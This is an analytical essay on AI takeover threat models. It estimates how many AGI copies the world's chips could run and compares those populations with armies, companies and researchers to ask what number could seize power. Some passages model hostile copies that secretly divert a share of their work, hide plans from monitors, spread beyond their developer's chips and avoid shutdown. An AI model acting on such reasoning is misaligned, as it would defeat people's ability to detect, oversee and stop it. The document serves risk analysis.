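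The figure of 6 billion assumes that a model trained with nearly 10,000 times GPT-4's compute costs no more per token. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, justified assuming flat costs by citing OpenAI's prices, which had not risen between GPT-3 and GPT-4. The calculation starts from ChatGPT's estimated traffic in 2024, about 9 million tokens a second, which measures how much people used the service rather than how much the chips could have produced.

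The paper concludes that the first AGI population would probably be between tens of thousands and hundreds of millions of human-equivalents, with most methods pointing to the higher end. The average of all its estimates is 2.8 billion, or 61 million without the ten highest and ten lowest. Neither average is much use, because the estimates cover different years and a few very large values dominate the total. The paper suggests choosing a year and using the estimates for that year.

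### One company's chips

A developer has more chips than its latest training run used. If training runs take only 10% of its computing power, switching all of it to running copies would give ten times as many copies as the chips used for training alone could run. *Counting AGIs* cites an Epoch AI finding that an even split between training and running is close to optimal, in which case switching would give only twice as many.

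Epoch AI's estimate of 7 million digital workers at OpenAI in 2025 covers only the 44% of the company's chips used for inference. If OpenAI had stopped all training and research and run GPT-5 on all its chips, the same conversion would give about 16 million.

An AI developer may use many more or fewer chips than it owns. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) explains that Anthropic and OpenAI mostly rent chips from cloud companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle. Google DeepMind uses only some of Google's chips, because Google rents many of them to other firms or uses them for other internal work. Developers rarely disclose which chips they have, so Epoch AI often infers the number from electrical power and spending.

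Spending gives another rough estimate of how many copies could be run. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic's bill for compute and infrastructure came to just under $10 billion between July and September 2026, or about $4.5 million an hour. At 01.me's prices of $5 to $9 per agent-hour, that would pay for 500,000 to 900,000 agents running at once. The same money would pay for more agents if they were run at cost, but much of it presumably goes to training and research.

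### All the world's chips

The world's AI chips passed a combined 15 million H100-equivalents in January 2026, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026), and by May Epoch AI put the total at around 20 million. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom alone shipped Google TPU chips equivalent to about 2 million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. The forum calculation that used 80 chips per human assumed about the same output from Nvidia for a whole year.

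Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates how many tokens a large part of this stock could produce. It covers the 3.4 million Nvidia GB200 and GB300 chips sold by the end of 2025, about 40% of the world's supply, and supposes that they all run Kimi K2.6, an open model with a trillion parameters. The chips sit in racks of 72. To answer a batch of requests, a rack must do arithmetic and move data in and out of memory. It can do both at once, so the time for the batch is whichever takes longer:

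t = max(t_arithmetic, t_data)

To serve B users at once, each with a request of 8,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens, a rack of GB200s needs about 1.5 × B milliseconds for the arithmetic and 869 + 0.5 × B milliseconds to move the data. Nearly all of the 869 milliseconds goes to reading the model's parameters from memory once for each output token, which takes the same time however many users there are. Adding users therefore raises total output until there are about 870 of them. Beyond that, arithmetic sets the limit, and each new user only slows down the others. With 25,000 input tokens, the rack reaches this limit at about 130 users.

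In practice, chips run below their rated speeds. Epoch AI fitted its calculation to 111 test runs of a closely related model and found that the chips reached about 65% of their rated arithmetic speed and 30% of their rated memory speed. Accounting for this lowered the estimate for short requests from over 600,000 tokens a second per GB200 rack to 400,000.

Epoch AI required at least 35 tokens a second for each user. Dividing the total output by 35 gives the largest number of sessions the chips could run at once.

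| Input tokens per 1,000 output tokens | Output tokens per second | Sessions at 35 tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 20 billion | 570 million |
| 25,000 | 6 billion | 170 million |
| 128,000 | 500 million | 14 million |

The same chips can run forty times as many short chats as long agent sessions. But the calculation leaves out the reuse of cached input between requests, so the 14 million figure is probably too low for agents with long histories.

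These figures count sessions, not human-equivalents. A session running at 35 tokens a second produces 126,000 tokens an hour. At GPT-5's rates of token use, that is enough to do software work that would take a human between 0.13 and 1.3 hours.

In October 2026, Jason Li of Epoch AI published *How many AI agents could run on the AI chips shipped through 2027?*, a forecast for the end of 2027. According to the summary in Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*, memory shipped through 2027 could run 33 to 171 million agents at once on frontier models (the most capable available), or billions on efficient open models. The estimate combines the supply of high-bandwidth memory (the fast memory packaged with AI chips), benchmarks of how quickly machines serve models, and the hourly cost of an agent.

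Memory limits how many agents a rack can run. A GB200 rack has 13.4 terabytes of memory, and Kimi K2.6 takes up half a terabyte. A history of 128,000 tokens takes about 4 gigabytes, so roughly 3,000 agents with histories of that length fit in one rack, however fast its processors are. A model that needs more memory for the same history would leave room for fewer. Developers of frontier models publish little about their architecture, which may be one reason Li's range for those models is wide.

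Multiplying 33 to 171 million by 4.2 to adjust for working hours gives roughly the 140 to 700 million full-time employees in Li and Bye's article. If agents in 2027 also run at 35 tokens a second and work at GPT-5's rates, the supply at any moment is between 4 million and 215 million human-equivalents, before adjusting for working hours.

Dean expected the world's stock of hardware to reach 100 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2027. With that stock, the forecast implies that each frontier agent would take up between 0.6 and 3 H100-equivalents, compared with 0.07 for one of Epoch AI's digital workers in 2025. Some of the gap may come from larger models and longer histories, and some from measuring memory in H100-equivalents, a unit based on arithmetic.

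The billions of agents on open models would matter for the scarcity argument only if those models could do a professional's job.

### More compute per task

Most of the token-based counts treat a token from the AI as equal to a token of human thought. In *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), Toby Ord points out that if developers reach human level by having models use much more computation on each task, the same chips can run fewer copies. If an AI needs a hundred times as much compute per task, they can run only a hundredth as many. Davidson's 300,000 would become 3,000, and Li's 33 to 171 million would become 330,000 to 1.7 million.

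Strictly, the hundredfold drop is in the number of human-equivalents. If the model writes a hundred times as much text before it answers, the chips can run about as many sessions as before (fewer if the long text fills up the memory), but each takes a hundred times as long to finish its work. If the model instead makes a hundred attempts in parallel and picks the best, a hundred sessions do the work of one.

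*Counting AGIs* allows for this with a factor called capabilities per token. A value of 0.001 means that the AI needs a thousand times as many tokens as a person for the same work. The printed formula divides by this factor, which would make the population a thousand times larger. It should multiply:

population = compute × capabilities per token / compute per AGI

A commenter under the post extended Ord's line of thought, guessing that the first transformative AI will need every available trick for using more compute, possibly including running millions of copies as a swarm. In that case, the copies would together make up one transformative AI. Another commenter agreed that the first system might be this inefficient, but expected it to find ways to make itself more efficient within hours or days. The first commenter doubted this, because a single Einstein-level researcher might speed up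 the existing AI labs only slightly.

Recent price trends suggest the penalty would shrink over years, not days. Epoch AI found that the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. At that rate, falling costs would offset a hundredfold increase in compute per task in a little under two years. But part of the fall comes from cheaper and better chips, and that part does not help anyone run more copies on the chips they already have. Developers may also spend the savings on still more compute per task.

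### The commanded share

The training-based counts in *Counting AGIs* assume that the first AGIs run only on chips their developer already has. The paper's reasons are that rival firms would be competing for additional chips, and that a government running the project would probably keep the model off outside machines for security.

One commenter objected that we should often ask how many AGIs could run on most of the world's compute. A company whose AI could do any remote job could earn far more from a rented chip than other customers could, so it would outbid them. If two companies had such an AI, the chips would run AGIs whichever company won the bidding. Copies could also spread if somebody leaked or stole the model, or if the AIs escaped human control. The commenter accepted that the AIs might at first be confined to their developer's chips, but expected this to last only a few months.

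Taylor, one of the post's authors, replied that the period might be substantial. The post had argued that AI progress could stall around human level, for example through a technical plateau, a government pause or a war that disrupted chip production. The commenter answered that these events would delay the training of new models but would not stop an existing model from spreading to existing chips. The authors partly agreed, but still thought that a barely general AI would be less likely to escape, that only a few other developers would be close behind, and that long-term contracts would tie up some of the world's compute.

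The commenter is right that a halt in progress would not limit the number of copies. The evidence on how fast a developer can get more chips points to something between the two views. Anthropic, which rented most of the compute it used, increased its annual rate of spending on compute from $433 million in 2023 to nearly $40 billion in the third quarter of 2026. That 90-fold or so increase was very fast, but it took almost three years. Josh You estimates in Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together still used only 20 to 30% of the world's AI compute in 2025, though he describes these estimates as more tentative than Epoch AI's standard data. An AI that could do any remote job would raise much more money than the models of those years did, so its developer might expand faster.

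This dispute is about how many chips run the model. The commanded fraction, f, also depends on how many of the copies are hostile and how much of their work they can redirect. We can write it as

f = m × h × d

where *m* is the share of the supply that runs the model, *h* is the share of its copies that are hostile and cooperate with each other, and *d* is the share of those copies' work that they can turn to their own ends. Copies of one model start out with the same dispositions, so *h* may well be close to either zero or one. The last factor depends on how closely people watch the copies and how quickly they could shut them down.

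Suppose a model runs on a tenth of the world's supply, all its copies are hostile, and each can divert 1% of its work without anyone noticing. Then *f* is 0.1%, and the AIs would command the equivalent of 33,000 to 171,000 agents out of 33 million to 171 million. If they stopped hiding and people could not shut them down, *d* would rise to one and the number of agents they command would rise a hundredfold.

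Anthropic has reported that about 30,000 agents run at a time on its most-used internal platform. Its compute spending might pay for 500,000 to 900,000, but agents inside a developer work close to the systems that train and run the model, so their position may matter more than their number. At 35 tokens a second and GPT-5's rates, the 30,000 agents would amount to about 4,000 to 38,000 human-equivalents. The lowest threshold guessed in forum discussions, 5,000, is within that range.

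The table applies different shares to Li's forecast, with *h* and *d* both set to one, so it shows the most that hostile AIs could command from each set of chips. The 10% for one developer is roughly OpenAI's share at the end of 2025. The share for its training chips assumes that the developer uses half its chips for training and half for running models, though a single training run might use fewer than half.

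| Chips that hostile AIs direct | Share of world supply | Agents at the end of 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| One developer's training chips | 5% | 2 to 9 million |
| One developer's whole fleet | 10% | 3 to 17 million |
| OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together | 20 to 30% | 7 to 51 million |
| All AI chips in the United States | 72% | 24 to 123 million |
| All AI chips in the world | 100% | 33 to 171 million |

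The American share comes from Epoch AI, which estimates that 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. All the shares in the table come from past data and may be quite different by the end of 2027.

They also measure arithmetic, so they can understate how many agents the owner of the newest chips could run. Nvidia's Blackwell chips (including the GB200 and GB300) made up about half of the world's peak computing power in mid-2026 but 73% of its capacity for running agents, according to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза*. A developer with 10% of the world's computing power would have almost 15% of the agent capacity if all its chips were Blackwells, and a little over 5% if none were.

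Hostile AIs would find few idle chips to use. Epoch AI put demand at 200 million to 4 billion output tokens a second, and the capacity of the chips it studied at 500 million to 20 billion. It also found that demand was growing faster than supply. AIs that took over a large share of the world's chips would therefore interrupt work that customers were paying for, and people would notice. Diverting a little of the work on chips that already run the model would be harder to notice, but it would keep *d* small.

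If takeover required 10 million human-equivalents, and each agent counted as one, a single developer's training chips could not run enough agents in 2027, even if the AIs controlled all of them. The developer's whole fleet might or might not be enough, and the world's chips could run 3 to 17 times the number required.

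## Thresholds borrowed from counts of soldiers, workers and researchers

The 10 million in that last calculation comes from an exchange on a forum. Other writers convey the danger by comparing a number of AIs to a group of people, such as an army, a company's staff or the population of a country. Such a comparison gives a rough idea of how much work the AIs could do. To use the number as a threshold population, N\*, we also need a reason to think that this many AIs could take over and that far fewer could not.

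### Companies, armies and countries

Karnofsky's *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* has the most explicit set of comparisons. He supposed that a developer trains the first human-level AI around 2036 and then spends the same amount of computing power on running it. For the costs he drew on Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" report, which estimates the compute that such an AI would need partly from the brain's. Training takes 10^30 FLOP and each copy runs on 10^14 FLOP/s, so the budget covers

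10^30 / 10^14 = 10^16 seconds

of one copy's time. That is about 317 million years, enough to run several hundred million copies for a year each. Karnofsky set this against the staff of Intel or Google (over 1,000 times as many), the active and reserve personnel of the US armed forces (over 100 times as many) and the world's working-age population of about 5 billion (5 to 10% of it).

Karnofsky assumes that running a copy takes a tenth of the computing power in Cotra's central estimate, and using her figure for that input alone would reduce the population to about 30 million. He notes that using all of her central estimates would strengthen his point, but would also put human-level AI further in the future. The population also depends on the choice of a year. If the training run took 100 days, the chips used for it could run about 1.2 billion copies at once, for as long as the developer kept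 the chips. Because copies could work through nights and weekends, 317 million of them would work as many hours as about 1.3 billion full-time employees.

A commenter asked whether the developer would still have the chips after training. A company that owns its supercomputer can reuse it, but one that rents has to pay again and may have spent its whole budget. Karnofsky replied that if investors had funded a speculative training run, at least as much money again would probably be available once the AI turned out to be transformative.

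He starts from a population of several hundred million AIs, but doesn't claim that this many could defeat humanity. Since the copies can do the work of highly paid people, he expects them to earn money that pays for more hardware, and to find ways of running more copies on the hardware they have. Both would push the population into the billions and could give it an economy at least as big as the human one. His claim that human-level skill would be enough to defeat humanity applies to that later population. He compares it to a huge and growing number of skilled people on another planet who try to bring down civilisation using only the internet. We would worry about them even if none was a genius and none could set foot on Earth.

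The comparisons with Google and the US military therefore describe only the first year, and the essay's threshold is still roughly the size of the human population. Karnofsky doesn't think smaller numbers are safe, though. If the world deliberately kept human-level AIs few and left most computing power to other uses, he thinks one escaped AI could be enough to start with, because it would have so much hardware to expand onto.

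In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compares advanced AI to a "country of geniuses" that appears somewhere in the world around 2027, and asks what a national security adviser should make of it. The country has, say, 50 million people, all much more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, statesman or technologist, and it takes ten cognitive actions for every one that other countries take. Amodei thinks that if it chose to, it would have "a fairly good shot at taking over the world", either militarily or through influence and control.

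Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quoted the passage among Amodei's "specific warnings", which makes 50 million sound more like a forecast than it does in the essay. Amodei doesn't explain how he chose the figure. His definition of powerful AI has only "millions of instances". He expects a developer to be able to run that many around 2027, at 10 to 100 times human speed, on the resources that trained the model. Five million instances at ten times human speed would do as much thinking as 50 million people. Amodei may have reached 50 million this way, although he gives the imagined country a speed advantage on top of its population.

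The lower number is closer to what the hardware could run. Li forecasts that in 2027 one developer's training chips could run 2 to 9 million agents. Even at the top of the range, running fifty million would take nearly all the combined computing power of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI.

Amodei points out that people have had the same worry about human countries, such as Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union. Both had more than 50 million people and neither took over the world, so his argument that his imagined country would be dangerous must rest mostly on its skill and speed. We therefore can't treat his 50 million and Karnofsky's several hundred million as two estimates of the same quantity. Karnofsky's AIs are about as capable as people, while Amodei's are more capable than the best people, so presumably fewer of Amodei's would be enough to take over.

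### Researchers

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, compares AIs with the people who now do AI research. Reasoning from the chips used for training, as Davidson had done for GPT-4, they expect a developer to be able to run many millions of copies within a few years. If each copy matches a top researcher, the AIs will do the work of millions of top researchers. Eth and Davidson estimate that perhaps hundreds of thousands of people do any kind of AI software research, and that most of them don't work on the most advanced systems.

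Eth and Davidson, like Ord, allow for AIs that need much more compute per task. If the first AIs able to do all of this research need thousands of seconds of thinking to match one second of an expert's, 10 million of them would do only as much as a few thousand people. Eth and Davidson expect efficiency gains to close this gap soon after such AIs arrive.

The number of automated researchers affects how fast AI improves, but in their model it doesn't determine whether progress speeds up or slows down. Their simplified example starts with a single AI that writes one research paper a month. Two papers contain enough new ideas to run twice as many AIs on the same chips, so the first doubling takes two months. If the next doubling takes three papers, the two AIs write them in a month and a half, and each later doubling is faster still if the pattern continues. If it takes six papers, they need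 three months, and progress slows. Progress accelerates only if each doubling takes less than twice as much research as the one before.

An Epoch AI analysis that they cite found that efficiency in image recognition doubled about 1.4 times for each doubling of cumulative research, where anything above one means acceleration. The 5th to 95th percentile range is 0.8 to 2.4, so the data don't settle whether progress would accelerate. The analysis also measured the efficiency of training a model, while the example is about the efficiency of running one. Real AI research needs chips for experiments, which could slow the process, and the example ignores this.

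AI research could start accelerating with a single AI, so comparing AIs with the human research workforce can't give us a minimum number for takeover. The comparison does help show how long any threshold would last as a safeguard. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* describes a possible millionfold increase in effective compute, a measure that counts better software as if it were more hardware. This could turn 30,000 AIs that match top experts and think at 30 times human speed into 30 million superintelligent AIs that think at 120 times human speed. Multiplying numbers by speed gives a rise from 900,000 human-equivalents to 3.6 billion, before any allowance for the greater skill of each AI. The AIs would go from well below a threshold of 10 million to far above it without any new chips.

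The exchange that produced the 10 million figure was also about research. Cannell, whose case against rapid self-improvement appears above, had also written *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* (2023), which disputes the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's prediction that an AI improving itself this way would kill everyone. In the exchange, he assumed that such an AI would need the power of 10 billion human brains. He put each brain at ten GPUs (the type of chip that includes the H100) and 10 kilowatts, or 100 billion GPUs and 100 terawatts in total, about 30 times US energy consumption.

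The commenter who answered with 10 million was probably habryka, a LessWrong user who had already objected under *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* that a superintelligence could simply build a brain the size of a factory. The commenter thought this requirement of 10 billion was at least five orders of magnitude too high. That implies an estimate of 100,000 or fewer, at least a hundred times lower than the 10 million, which was a generous allowance. At Cannell's ten GPUs per brain, 10 million brains would need 100 million GPUs, about as many H100-equivalents as Dean expected the whole world to have at the end of 2027. A population of 100,000 would need a million, slightly fewer than OpenAI had in 2025.

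The commenter justified such a low figure by saying that people lose an enormous amount of effort coordinating with each other through a global economy. Another participant added that at any moment most people are stacking shelves, driving or relaxing rather than working on the problem in question, and that in many important tasks no number of average people can replace one expert.

Cannell's answer removed much of the disagreement. His large figure was for the intellectual work of creating an entirely new route to much better computing hardware, which he put at around as much as has accumulated in today's chip manufacturing. That is the right quantity to estimate when arguing about how fast an AI could improve itself. He thought a takeover would probably need less work, but he didn't say how much.

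However, the number of copies needed to do a given amount of work depends on how long the AIs have before somebody stops them. If the new hardware took a million person-years of research, and the work divided perfectly, ten million human-equivalents could finish in about five weeks, while 10,000 would need a century.

### The human groups in chips

Official counts exist for most of the groups writers use as yardsticks. Walmart, the largest private employer, reports about 2.1 million staff, and the US armed forces have about as many active and reserve members combined. UNESCO counted 8.9 million full-time-equivalent researchers worldwide for 2018. According to World Bank figures, the armed forces of all countries had about 27 million members around 2020, including paramilitary forces, and the world's labour force was about 3.7 billion in 2024. Private AI developers don't have to publish their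 headcounts. OpenAI and Anthropic each had a few thousand staff in 2025, and the table uses 5,000 for one developer and 300,000 for the world's AI software researchers.

The last two columns convert each group into H100-equivalents at two very different rates. Epoch AI's median for OpenAI's chips in 2025 implies 0.07 H100-equivalents per worker, while the forum calculation about Nvidia's output assumed 80.

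| Group | People | Chips at 0.07 per person | Chips at 80 per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff of one leading AI developer | 5,000 | 350 | 400,000 |
| Human researchers in AI software | 300,000 | 21,000 | 24 million |
| Walmart's staff | 2.1 million | 150,000 | 170 million |
| US armed forces, active and reserve | 2.1 million | 150,000 | 170 million |
| All researchers | 8.9 million | 620,000 | 710 million |
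| Armed forces of all countries | 27 million | 1.9 million | 2.2 billion |
| Amodei's imagined country | 50 million | 3.5 million | 4 billion |
| Karnofsky's first population of copies | 317 million | 22 million | 25 billion |
| World labour force | 3.7 billion | 260 million | 300 billion |

In May 2026 the world had around 20 million H100-equivalents. If each human-equivalent needs 0.07 chips, they could run about 290 million human-equivalents, which is more than a hundred times the size of the US armed forces and close to Karnofsky's first population. If each needs 80 chips, they could run only 250,000, which is about an eighth of the US armed forces and fewer than the table's figure for AI software researchers.

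The lower conversion still covers only software work. The row for Amodei's "country of geniuses" counts each genius as an ordinary worker because there is no measured cost for an AI of that kind.

### From headcount to takeover

Knowing that AIs match some group in number tells us little about whether they could take over, because groups of the same size can differ greatly in power. Walmart has about as many people as the US armed forces but could not fight a war, while the armed forces could fight almost any country in the world. Comparing headcounts can also understate the threat, since small forces have sometimes conquered much larger populations.

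Much of the difference comes from organisation. The world's researchers outnumber the US armed forces by about four to one, but they work for thousands of separate and often rival institutions, and nobody can order them to act together. Karnofsky's essay starts by assuming organisation. It asks what would happen if human-level AIs cooperated to overthrow humanity, and leaves for later whether they would. A commenter doubted it, arguing that if powerful AIs pursue their goals to extremes, even a small difference between two systems' goals might end their cooperation, and that fierce competition between them might give people time to react. Karnofsky replied that there was no clear answer, but that if developers made all the AIs by very similar methods, he saw a reasonably high chance that they would share goals or find it easier to work with each other than with humans.

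Cooperation is easiest among copies of a single model, and Amodei expects them to collaborate as people do, perhaps with some groups specially trained for particular tasks. If the copies waste less effort than a human organisation, a threshold based on that organisation's headcount will be too high. A threshold based on the number of soldiers in an army will be too low, because it leaves out the officers, supply lines and years of joint training that the army already has when the war begins.

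Comparing AIs with soldiers by number also leaves out weapons. The 27 million members of the world's armed forces are dangerous to governments because of the equipment they hold, and 50 million AIs in a data centre would start with none. Amodei calls the AIs' lack of a body the best possible counterargument to his warning. He answers that AIs could take control of existing robotic equipment, such as self-driving cars, and speed up the development of more. He also doubts that control requires physical presence, since people already do a great deal on behalf of others they have never met.

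Karnofsky's answer depends more on what people do beforehand. He expects companies and governments to use AIs throughout the economy because it is profitable, and perhaps to put them in charge of large numbers of robots and weapons. On this view, the same number of AIs is much more dangerous if people have already given them equipment and authority. N\* would fall as people came to rely on AI, even if the AIs did not change.

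The need for secrecy can make a large population worse off than a small one. Human-level AIs that run in known data centres would have to hide what they were planning, and Karnofsky accepts that if their intentions became obvious, people could attack or shut down a few sites and drastically reduce their numbers. Suppose each copy has a probability q of giving the plan away. If the copies are independent, the chance that at least one of n copies does so is

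1 − (1 − q)^n

If each copy independently has a one-in-a-million chance of exposing the group, the chance of exposure is 1% with 10,000 copies, 63% with a million, and nearly 100% with 10 million. Real copies would not be independent, and monitoring that catches one might catch the rest. Still, AIs that depend on surprise might prefer to involve only a few of their copies, because each additional one raises the risk of exposure.

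Exposure might not end a takeover attempt, though. Karnofsky expects scattered incidents in which AIs cause trouble, but he doesn't expect the world to give up AI as a result. He expects most of the hostile copies to behave well and wait, as discontented people do before a revolution. Cannell, who rejects the prediction of sudden doom, also expects power-seeking AIs to act covertly. He thinks people would remain valuable to them as workers long after AIs had taken most of the better-paid intellectual jobs.

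Opposition matters at least as much as secrecy. Karnofsky writes that what counts is the total number and resources of AIs versus humans, so the threshold is a ratio, not a fixed number. But some of the AIs may be on the human side. Suppose the world's chips run 33 million agents at the end of 2027, the bottom of Li's range for frontier models, and a tenth of them are hostile. The 3.3 million hostile agents would number about one and a half times the US armed forces. That comparison leaves out the other 29.7 million agents, which would outnumber the hostile ones by nine to one and which people could use to find and stop the attempt.

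Karnofsky considers this balance of power a reasonable objection to many horror stories about AI. He thinks it fails if AIs everywhere have goals that differ from ours and are willing to coordinate, because the 29.7 million would change sides or refuse to help. We can't determine which of the two would happen from comparisons with armies and companies.

The human part of the opposition is also hard to count in advance. A commenter on Karnofsky's essay argued that people would have a stronger incentive to unite against an AI takeover than they have in a civil war, where interests conflict, because a takeover would be bad for virtually everyone. The commenter thought this only a weak objection, given humanity's uneven record of cooperating on global problems. Karnofsky had argued that people in revolutions can go from not fighting to fighting very quickly once they see a chance to win together,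 and that if AIs did the same, the warning signs might come too late to act on.

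## What a group of copies can do that one cannot

Ten million human-equivalents could finish a million person-years of research in about five weeks only if the work divided perfectly. Most projects include steps that have to wait for earlier ones. If a project takes W person-years in total, and its longest chain of dependent steps takes D years at human speed, then n copies working at human speed need at least

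max(W / n, D) years

Suppose D is five years. Then 200,000 copies working at human speed can finish the million person-years in five years, and raising their number to 10 million does not bring the date forward. If the 200,000 copies instead think 50 times as fast as people, they also amount to 10 million human-equivalents, but they can get through the same chain in about five weeks, provided none of it involves waiting for an experiment.

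*The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) argues that coming up with new insights is fundamentally serial, so extra instances of an AI don't help with it, although they do help with routine engineering. An AI that thinks 100 times faster than a researcher could still produce a year's worth of insights in a few days. The paper's argument is based on a theoretical model of effort, not an experiment with different numbers of agents.

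Copies also waste effort by repeating each other's work. If a problem has 1,000 promising approaches and 1,000 copies each pick one at random, they will try only about 630 of them. With a shared list of who is doing what, they could try all 1,000. But the list won't help with an approach that every copy wrongly dismisses, and copies of one model are likely to dismiss the same things.

Other effects make a group more capable than its members working separately. One copy can share a discovery so that the others don't have to make it themselves, and copies can specialise. Some tasks are also beyond any single copy in the time available, so a group may complete them when no number of separate attempts would.

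### Dividing research among copies

Phil Trammell, the head of economics at Epoch AI, makes the case for a limit on how many copies are useful in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026). The paper begins by comparing research with production. If we double all the workers, machines and land used to make a good, we can make at least twice as much of it, because we can do the same thing twice. But two research teams doing the same thing may write the same paper, and the second paper is worth almost nothing.

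The growth models that economists and AI forecasters normally use allow for diminishing returns to researchers, but they assume that each doubling of researchers speeds up progress by the same proportion, however many there already are. If a doubling made research 40% faster, for example, a million times as many researchers would make it more than 800 times faster, and another millionfold increase would multiply the speed by more than 800 again. Trammell finds this implausible. He imagines engineers trying to raise the productivity of a robot factory. However many of today's engineers join the effort, they will not double it in ten minutes, because they have to find improvements, install them and test them, probably several times over.

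He therefore adds a second ingredient, parallelization technology, which is whatever lets people or AIs divide research, carry out the parts at the same time and put the results together. Whichever is scarcer sets the limit:

effective research = min(raw research inputs, inputs that parallelization technology can absorb)

If the available tools can usefully divide the work among only 10,000 AI researchers, a million would achieve no more than 10,000 could. Better tools raise this limit. For example, an accurate simulator of the robot factory would let engineers test many changes at once. Trammell cites Anthropic's development of agent teams as an example from AI.

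Even with more chips, AI researchers could not get around the limit by running every experiment at once. A model with 10 trillion parameters has 2 to the power of 10 trillion possible settings even if each parameter can only be 0 or 1, which is too many for anyone to store. Some calculations in each training run also have to wait for earlier ones, so more chips allow more runs side by side, but shortening a single run takes better technology, such as faster chips. The researchers must also avoid overlapping plans, learn from one another and combine their results.

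In the past, Trammell thinks, parallelization technology has usually kept up, so that the shortage of researchers mattered more. That could change if AIs took over research and their numbers exploded. He distinguishes three cases:

| How fast parallelization technology improves | What happens after AIs automate research |
|---|---|
| At least as fast as effective research inputs grow | Progress accelerates as the usual models predict |
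| Faster than the technological frontier advances, but slower than research inputs grow | Progress still explodes, but later |
| Only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth | Growth may be faster than before, but does not keep accelerating |

Nobody has good evidence on which case applies to AI research. Trammell expects automation to bring a large one-time improvement, because new copies can start with the same knowledge and share code and experiment records without years of training. They presumably also won't be tempted to leave and found a competitor, so they can more easily trust each other with their work. But copies today have highly correlated biases. He argues that this would be a problem even for copies as good as Einstein, because physicists might have developed quantum mechanics faster with one Einstein and one Bohr than with a hundred Einsteins. He expects that developers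 will eventually make AI teams more varied in their thinking than human teams.

This argument applies to only part of a takeover. Planning is like research, in that working out the same plan twice adds nothing. Persuasion is more like production, because a copy does useful work even when it tells one person what another copy has already told someone else. So even if a limit on parallel research left a hostile population with far more copies than it could use for planning, the extra copies could still have plenty to do.

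### The cap from scarce experiments

Even perfectly coordinated researchers may run out of chips for their experiments. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) examines this objection using a standard formula for production from two inputs:

Y = [αK^ρ + (1 − α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Y is the pace of progress in AI software, K is the compute available, L is the amount of thinking AIs put into research, and α sets the relative weight of K and L. Forethought assumes the two have equal weight (α = 0.5). The substitution parameter, ρ, describes how well one input can replace the other. If ρ is below zero, neither can fully replace the other.

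Set K and L to 1 today, keep K fixed and let L grow without limit. With a negative ρ, the term L^ρ shrinks towards zero and leaves

Y = 0.5^(1/ρ)

For ρ = −0.2 this is 0.5^(−5), or 32. An unlimited number of AI researchers, however brilliant, would then speed up progress only about 30 times. The formula also gives the speed-up along the way:

| Increase in AI research labour | ρ = −0.4 | ρ = −0.2 | ρ = 0 |
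|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 2.4 times faster | 2.8 times faster | 3.2 times faster |
| 1,000 times | 4.9 | 10 | 32 |
| 100,000 times | 5.5 | 20 | 320 |
| Unlimited | 5.7 | 32 | no cap |

Epoch AI used a value of about −0.4, estimated for workers and machines in US manufacturing, to suggest that a shortage of compute would soon stop an acceleration driven by software alone. Economists' estimates for other parts of the economy range from −1.2 to −0.15, which puts the cap between 2 and 100 times.

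Forethought replies that these estimates are weak evidence about AI research because they come from data in which the ratio of labour to capital varied by a factor of about two, while automated research could change it by many orders of magnitude. The estimates also measure the effect of more workers, not of smarter or faster ones. In a survey of eight AI researchers, the median guess was that a company would progress six times faster if all its researchers were as good as its best one rather than its median one.

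Forethought also disputes that the supply of experiments is fixed. When algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments at a given level of capability. A sceptic can answer that only experiments close in size to the largest models count, and that their number stays the same. Forethought points out that progress did not slow over the past ten years, even though the world's capacity for such experiments fell because the largest training runs grew faster than the stock of chips. Researchers might also find methods that need fewer experiments. Over longer periods, economists tend to find values of ρ closer to zero, perhaps because firms reorganise to use whatever has become plentiful. Fast-thinking AIs might reorganise their research in days or weeks.

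Forethought concludes that ρ most likely lies between −0.2 and 0. This depends heavily on its view that a cap below 10 times is implausible and one below 30 rather unlikely. It bases that view on conversations with AI researchers and on thinking through what they could do with abundant labour, and it accepts that a sceptic could simply believe the cap is low. It estimates a 10 to 40% chance of a software intelligence explosion, meaning at least a 100,000-fold increase in effective training compute within a year on existing hardware.

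If adding copies alone could speed up AI research by at most 30 times, a year's progress could still take as little as 12 days, so that cap would not be reassuring by itself. The cap limits how soon a small population could become a more capable one, but whether a population of a given size could take over is a separate question.

*CompoundingKernel* (2026) describes a shortage of this kind in a project that used AI agents to write faster programs for GPUs. More than a thousand agent sessions shared a set of GPUs for testing. Early on, about five requests were waiting for each GPU, yet the GPUs were busy only about 13% of the time, because agents reserved them while doing other work. After a restart that fixed this and changed several other things, the same GPUs tested 3.6 times as many candidate programs an hour. Adding agents would probably only have lengthened the queue, although nobody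 has yet varied their number to check.

### Experiments that vary the number of agents

Zhan, Song and colleagues at Microsoft Research (2026) ran the sort of experiment that Trammell calls for in *Agensh*, but with an engineering task instead of research. They gave groups of agents a working program that the agents could run but not read. The agents had six hours, without internet access, to write a new program that behaved the same way, and hidden tests measured how closely it matched. The programs were the five hardest of 200 in a benchmark called ProgramBench, and included FFmpeg, which processes video, and the PHP programming language.

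All the agents used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and had the same instructions apart from an identification number, and none was in charge. Each agent announced which part it would work on, wrote and checked it, and merged it into the shared program. Agents also posted what they had learned, including their failures, so that others would not repeat them.

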